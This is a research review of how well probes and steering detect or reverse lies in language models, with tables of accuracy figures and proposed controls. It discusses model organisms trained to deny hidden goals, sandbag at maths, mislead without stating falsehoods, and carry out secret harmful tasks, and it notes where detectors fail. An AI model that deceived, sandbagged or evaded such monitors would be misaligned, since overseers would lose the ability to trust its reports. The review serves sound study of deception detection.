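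The tests included three detectors that use a model's internals or output probabilities. One was Apollo's instruction-pair probe. Another, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no answer to whether its last message was a lie. The third classifies the model's output probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is chance.

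| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. Apollo's probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest reply 75% of the time, but Cooney and Africa had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that setting was wrong for these models. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

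Training is not the only cause either. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the behaviour about the user's gender, Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still performed near chance. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that training caused its drop on the trained version.

The failure on the prompted version is consistent with the detector recognizing deceptive prompts rather than lies. In the main set of prompted lies, honest and lying replies follow different prompts, so a detector can succeed by telling the prompts apart. In the gender test, the model lies about the user's gender and answers honestly about other things, such as the user's age, under the same prompt.

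Asking a model what it believes can also fail on trained lies. *Confidently Deceptive* examined models trained to answer falsely when the message contains an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some reported high belief in their false answers, because the training changed either what they represent as true or what they report.

### Why a later study did better

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much stronger results on seven of the same kinds of model organism. With honest answers to control questions as the comparison, their best-performing design had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Several things differed:

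- The training data, called FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of situations. The Did-You-Lie probe learned from answers about which country a city is in.
- Their axial probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. The Did-You-Lie probe reads one token at one layer.
- They used only the newer of the two base models, and different questions about the hidden behaviour.

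Simple one-layer probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the more elaborate probe accounts for roughly half to all of the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate the other causes. The text used in the comparison also still included the model's reasoning, where the model states the hidden goal.

The main test removed the reasoning and added an eighth model organism. It compared false denials of a model's own goal with honest denials of goals it did not have. The axial probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.91. The model's own probabilities for answering "yes" or "no" to "Did you respond truthfully?" did equally well. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies.

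The lowest figure came from a model trained to do badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model does not always represent itself as having this goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when an example of the model's deliberate mistakes appeared earlier in the conversation.

The eighth organism is a good control for topic. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company that rents out computer chips, but has no such goal with customers on the free tier. Only one line of the system prompt differs between the two. For enterprise customers, the probe separated false denials of this goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free customers, the denial of this goal was honest, and the AUROC was 0.745. A probe that ignored the question's subject should have scored 0.5 there, so the subject probably contributes to the signal but cannot explain all of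 it.

These results show that probes can detect some trained lies, but they do not show when the model committed to those lies, because the probe in this test reads a follow-up question placed after the finished denial.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also monitored agents that had an ordinary task and a secret one, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account. Their best AUROC was 0.987. However, a step counts as positive only once the agent has begun the secret task. Earlier steps count as negative, even though the agent had its secret instructions from the start. The AUROC therefore measures how well a probe detects that the agent has begun the secret task, not whether it has committed to doing so.

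### Deception without a false statement

A guest who asks whether a broken lift is working might hear that an engineer services it every month. If that is true, a probe for falsehood has no false statement to detect, even though the answer leads the guest to expect a working lift.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses 97 questions, each with an honest reply, a lie and a reply that misleads without being false. For example, a model asked what hippos eat could mislead by answering that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading reply 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B 22 times.

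Berger then trained probes on true and false statements, presented alone or as answers to questions, and tested the probes on all three kinds of reply.

| Model | Training statements | Lies flagged | Misleading replies flagged | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | As answers | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
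| Gemma-2-9B | As answers | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | As answers | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Training the probes on answers helped them judge misleading replies in every model. They may have improved partly by recognising that a remark about predators does not answer a question about hippos, which would not help with a subtler evasion. Berger inserted the replies, so the probes judged finished text rather than a model's plan to mislead.

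Omission is even harder to test. EleutherAI points out that an agent's report on a long task can mislead through what it leaves out, without containing any clearly false claim for a researcher to label. Researchers who define commitment as the point where a false answer becomes settled would find no such point in that report. They could also mistake a switch from lying to misleading by omission for a return to honesty.

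### Controls for a study of timing

A study that wants to date a commitment from a probe's score needs a control for each rival explanation.

| What else could explain the signal | Control |
|---|---|
| The next word | Train a second probe for the next relevant word, and compare lies with honest replies that share that word |
| An instruction or incentive in the prompt | Use many prompts, test on unseen ones, and compare lies with honest replies to the same prompt |
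| The topic or difficulty of the question | Require the probe to beat a classifier that sees only the question |
| Length or position | Match replies by length, and compare them at the same position |
| A tendency shared by all runs of a prompt | Generate many continuations from the token in question and count how many end in a lie |
| A reaction to a lie already told | Use only tokens before the answer onset, with no follow-up question |
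| A signal of falsity alone | Include replies that mislead without a false statement |

A score that stays low also needs a control. Researchers can plant a weak signal, as Han and colleagues did, to check that the probe would find it, and they can train probes at several positions in case the signal has moved to another direction.

Resampling can also confirm a forecast without showing that the model has committed to lying. Suppose that at token 14 of the hotel reply, the probe forecasts an 80% chance of a lie, and 40 of 50 continuations from that token end in one. The forecast is accurate, but the model still tells the truth in one continuation out of five.

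## Can a commitment be reversed once it is found?

Suppose two hotel replies each have a 95% chance of ending in a lie, but a small change to the hidden states restores the honest answer in only one of them. Resampling gives both replies the same score, so only an intervention can distinguish them. If commitment means that an outcome is hard to reverse, the same change should work before the commitment and fail after it.

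### The same push at successive tokens

An ideal experiment would start with prompts that can lead to either a lie or an honest answer. Researchers would keep a lying reply up to some token, then generate many continuations without steering and many with a steering vector that favours honesty. They would repeat this from each later token, with the steering at the same strength and for the same number of tokens each time. They would also need to compare the results with steering by random vectors of the same size, because strong enough steering in any direction disrupts a model and may stop it lying by accident.

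The 40-token hotel reply shows why the continuations without a push matter. The table assumes the probe's forecasts are accurate, so a 95% forecast of a false answer means 5% of continuations are honest. An honest answer with probability *p* has log-odds of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Token | Text at that token | Honest without the push | Honest with the push | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
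| 4 | asking | 45% | 90% | 2.4 |
| 9 | guests | 20% | 90% | 3.6 |
| 21 | be | 10% | 70% | 3.0 |
| 29 | . | 5% | 55% | 3.1 |
| 31 | lift | 5% | 10% | 0.7 |

Between tokens 29 and 31, the forecast stays the same but the push loses most of its effect, as would be expected if the model had committed in the strongest sense.

The last column is needed because the same push changes different probabilities by different amounts. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% only to 7%. A researcher who looked only at the gain in probability, which falls from 38 points to 6, might conclude that the model had become harder to push, although the push raised the log-odds by 2 both times.

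### Steering while the outcome is open

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, came closest to this experiment. They first measured how open the outcome was at each token of a reply from Llama-3.2-3B. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, tries the most probable tokens at each position, generates several completions after each one, and weights the results:

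*o*ₜ(*A*) = Σ *p*(*w* | text before *t*) × (share of completions after *w* that end in answer *A*).

To steer towards an answer *A*, they took 500 runs that ended in *A* and 500 that did not, and subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first's. They added this vector at token *t* and every later token, and generated ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of these continuations that ended in *A*, minus *o*ₜ(*A*).

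In their main example, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. The model correctly calculates the cost as 25.00, but then writes that it can now calculate the "loss". The probability of the right answer collapses at that word, token 114, and steering towards the right answer almost stops working there too.

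Across the tokens of this reply, log steering success correlated with the log probability of the right answer (r = 0.57). Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is undecided. But part of the correlation is arithmetic. When the right answer is improbable, a constant push raises its probability by an amount roughly proportional to that probability, which produces a correlation on log scales even if the model's resistance to steering never changes. A later push also acts on fewer tokens, though this difference grows gradually and cannot explain a sudden drop in steering success at "loss".

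The steering analysis covers four questions, none about lying, and its main results do not include random steering directions for comparison. It supports the idea that steering stops working as the model settles on an answer, but it does not show that a settled answer is harder to change than the low probability of the alternatives would predict.

The same paper tests whether hidden states reveal the paths a model could still take. Linear probes predicted *o*ₜ from Llama's hidden states with an average error of 0.11, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Probes on Gemma-2-2B, a different model given the same text, had an error of 0.19, and always guessing the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, but Llama's hidden states contained some more. The probes were trained and tested on different tokens from the same replies, which probably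 made the task easier.

### Interventions on lies

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) reported an early success. The researchers gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat true-or-false statements, prompting it to lie in one run and to answer honestly in another. They then copied the output of selected attention heads from the honest run into the lying run. Using 50 statements, they identified 46 heads in layers 19 to 23 (0.9% of the model's heads). On scientific facts, copying these heads' outputs raised accuracy under the lying prompt from 4.4% to 83.0%, compared with 96.2% under the honest prompt. Copying in the other direction cut accuracy under the honest prompt to 19.5%.

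The same heads worked less well on other topics, with 68.8% accuracy on cities and 40.2% on inventions. A patch that merely destroyed the model's information about a statement would bring accuracy to about 50%, so only results well above that show the model has become honest.

The effect also depended on how many token positions the researchers patched:

| Positions patched before the answer | Accuracy on scientific facts |
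|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

Someone who patched only the last position would conclude that these heads hardly matter. The table doesn't show when the model committed to the lie, because each row includes all the patches from the row above and adds more.

Merrill and Srivastava intervened at commitment junctures, the sentences after which resampled continuations become deceptive much more often. At each juncture, they sampled an honest sentence that could have followed the same reasoning, then copied the activity of some attention heads from that sentence into the deceptive one. They chose the heads using only the card game. The sets ranged from 8 heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B (0.8% of the model's heads) to 128 in gpt-oss-20b (8.3%).

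Patching these heads reduced the deceptive sentence's average probability per token by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game, and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four environments. Patching random sets of the same number of heads typically changed it by less than 15%, though the change reached about 27% in gpt-oss-20b. The selected heads therefore matter beyond the card game. But the experiment measured the probability of only one particular sentence, and even if patching makes that sentence less likely, the model might write another deceptive one.

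In a second experiment, which measured behaviour, Merrill and Srivastava took ten points per environment, each just before a juncture where R1-Distill Qwen-7B was likely to deceive. They pushed the selected heads in an honest direction for the next 50 tokens, then let the model continue freely. Deception fell in every environment, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They attribute the modest effect partly to the model being able to return to deception once the push ended. They didn't test the same push starting after a juncture, so the result cannot show whether passing one makes deception harder to undo.

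*Before Agent Tells The Lie* added an honest direction at every layer during subsequent generation whenever its detector flagged a run as likely to end in a false report. The detector flagged 264 of the 500 test runs.

| Outcome without the push | Flagged runs | Honest with the push | Deceptive with the push | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

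The push made 56.0% of the flagged deceptive runs honest, and deception across the whole test set fell from 50.0% to 27.0%. But it also turned 27% of the flagged honest runs deceptive, which suggests that some runs may flip simply because the push disrupts the model. If disruption alone flipped deceptive runs at the same rate, it would account for about 58 of the 121 successes. The paper reports no comparison with a push in a random direction, which would help test this. The researchers also seem to have chosen the strength of the push using results from these same runs, which would make the figures somewhat optimistic.

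### Interventions on choices

Cox and colleagues took the direction that predicted a yes-or-no answer before the reasoning began and added it at every token the model then generated. This flipped more than half of the answers. A random direction of equal size also flipped many, but its effect levelled off at around 50% under strong pushes, which is the rate that guessing would produce on a question with two options. The predictive direction flipped more answers than the random one in every case, most clearly in the two largest models, which were robust to random pushes. Neither direction had much effect on a model trained to reason at length.

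Some steered replies stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues argue that the answer must have bypassed the written reasoning. But the steering was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it could have changed the answer directly. The changed answers show that the steering direction influences the answer, but they do not show that the answer was settled before the reasoning.

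Esakkiraja and colleagues used a similar design for decisions about whether to call a tool, but applied the push to the prompt as well. They report in the paper's summary that the push flipped 7% to 79% of decisions. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, the range was 11% to 79%, depending on the model, the set of requests and the direction of the push. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

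Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. On one set of requests, steering it towards calling a tool succeeded in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. When a user asked for a song, the steered model reasoned that the volume control could play it and set the volume to 100. Reasoning gives the steering more tokens to act on and produces text in favour of the new choice, which becomes part of the model's input.

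Zhang and colleagues changed the hidden state at a single position and recalculated the log-odds of "yes" versus "no". Their strongest intervention moved the log-odds by an average of 0.115 in the intended direction, but the preferred answer led by an average of 2.58. The preferred answer switched in 1.6% of states, and no final answer changed in a small test of complete replies. If the effect grew in proportion to the intervention's strength, reversing an average lead would take an intervention about 22 times as strong.

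They also tried steering through the attention heads whose output best predicted the log-odds. At the strongest setting, steering through these heads moved the log-odds by 0.026 on average, while steering through randomly chosen heads moved them by 0.070. Heads that predict a preference well are therefore not necessarily good places to change it.

### Repairing a mistake and causing one

Attempts to correct honest mistakes have had less success. Roy and colleagues shifted the activations of seven models along the direction that separated correct answers from hallucinations, just before the first token of the answer. They tried six strengths, shifting both toward and away from correct answers, and corrected no answers in any model. They cannot tell whether the direction plays no part in producing hallucinations or the shift was poorly configured.

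Correcting a wrong name is also harder than changing a yes-or-no answer. A direction averaged over hundreds of trivia questions might represent correctness in general, but it cannot supply the name of a particular cathedral. Pushing the model along this direction can help only if the model already has the right name available, and Yeom and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 3% to 10% of mistakes.

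A rate of exactly zero is still surprising, because Roy and colleagues report the same result when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. Some wrong answers should become right by chance when the model samples again. The intervention or the scoring may therefore be faulty.

Akarlar compared repairing mistakes with causing them. Using his split prompts, he copied the hidden state at one layer between a correct run and a hallucinated one after they had diverged. He copied from the correct run to repair a mistake and from the hallucinated run to cause one, with 24 trials per layer in each direction.

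| | Best layer | Average over 28 layers | Baseline reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Correct completion becomes a hallucination | 87.5% | 68.5% | None |

Akarlar concludes that a hallucination is like a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to climb out of. The missing baseline weakens this conclusion. On the 27 split prompts, 55% of ordinary completions were hallucinations, so many runs would go wrong without a patch. Almost 90% of the resamples used for the 10.4% baseline were either hallucinated or impossible to classify. A fair comparison would keep the start of each correct run, let the model finish it unpatched, and count how often it goes wrong.

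Choosing the highest of 28 noisy results also inflates the best-layer figures. If the true repair rate were 16% at every layer, there would still be about a 55% chance of at least one layer reaching 33.3%. Repeated tests of the same setting, layer 20 at the first step, gave repair rates from 12.5% to 29.2%, and corruption rates of 87.5% in one sweep and 58.3% in another.

Patching four steps in a row instead of one raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar takes this as a sign that escaping a hallucination requires sustained intervention, but the longer patch also raised the corruption rate, from 58.3% to 75.0%. Causing mistakes may be easier than repairing them, since there are many wrong answers and few right ones, but we can't tell from these figures how much easier it is.

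### Why the results differ

The studies applied their pushes in very different places and for very different lengths of time.

| Study | Where the push starts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Zur and colleagues | Each token in turn | To the end of the reply |
| *Localizing Lying in Llama* | Up to 30 positions before the answer | Up to the answer |
| Merrill and Srivastava, steering | Just before a juncture | 50 tokens |
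| *Before Agent Tells The Lie* | When the detector flags a run | The subsequent generation |
| Cox and colleagues | First token of the reasoning | To the end of the reply |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | The prompt | To the end of the reply |
| Zhang and colleagues | One position before the answer | One position |
| Roy and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | One position |
| Akarlar | One of the first few steps | One to four steps |

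The two studies that changed no final answers, by Zhang and colleagues and by Roy and colleagues, each pushed at a single position. The long pushes changed many answers. The studies also differ in models, tasks and directions, so duration may explain only part of the difference in results.

Steering strength is hard to compare across studies because some researchers multiply a vector by a chosen number and others measure strength in standard deviations of the hidden states. Increasing the strength works only up to a point. Cox and colleagues had to end most of their tests early because the models stopped giving readable answers, and stronger steering in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* produced more invalid runs.

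Models may also hold the same information in several places. If a researcher changes the hidden state at one token, later tokens can still recover the original answer by attending to earlier ones, which would explain why patching more positions worked better in LLaMA-2-70b-chat. In a preliminary experiment, Akarlar deleted a direction associated with hallucination during generation, but the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps.

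Finally, steering hidden states doesn't change the text already written. After the model has written that it will calculate the "loss", it can attend to that word when generating every later token. Replacing "loss" with "result" and steering again from the same point would show how much of the resistance to steering comes from the text. If steering became effective again, it would mean the word itself had been keeping the answer from changing.

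### What a reversal proves about timing

If a brief push at token 20 turns a lie into an honest answer, and random pushes of the same size do not, the lie was still reversible at token 20 by that method. Commitment in the strong sense, relative to that push, must come later. A push that starts at token 20 and continues to the end is weaker evidence, because its whole effect may come from token 32, just before the word "working". Most of the large effects come from these long pushes.

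A successful intervention also doesn't show that the model was still undecided. Researchers could force the word "broken" at token 33 however long the model had favoured "working", so a strong enough intervention can override any decision until the word is generated. Success also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to choose between lying and honesty, because the intervention may produce the same result through a different mechanism.

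A failed reversal is even harder to interpret, because the lie may no longer be reversible, or the push may be too weak, in the wrong layer or along a direction that no longer fits. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by showing that the same push works at a nearby earlier token, and by fitting a new direction at the later one. They should also decide in advance whether a correction counts as a reversal, since a model that has written "The lift is working" can still admit afterward that it isn't.

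Scalena and colleagues ran the closest existing test of intervening before and after a commitment, but they altered numbers in the text rather than changing the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues propose the equivalent test on hidden states as future work, and no study described here has run it on lies.

Merrill and Srivastava's data would be a good starting point because it already locates thousands of junctures. Researchers could find two sets of partial traces from which 80% of continuations are deceptive. Traces in the first set would have just passed a juncture, while those in the second would have started near 80% and passed none. Researchers could then apply the same 50-token push to both sets. Because the starting rates are equal, they could not explain a difference in the push's effect. If the push worked less well on the first set, that would be evidence that a juncture makes a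 lie harder to reverse as well as more likely.
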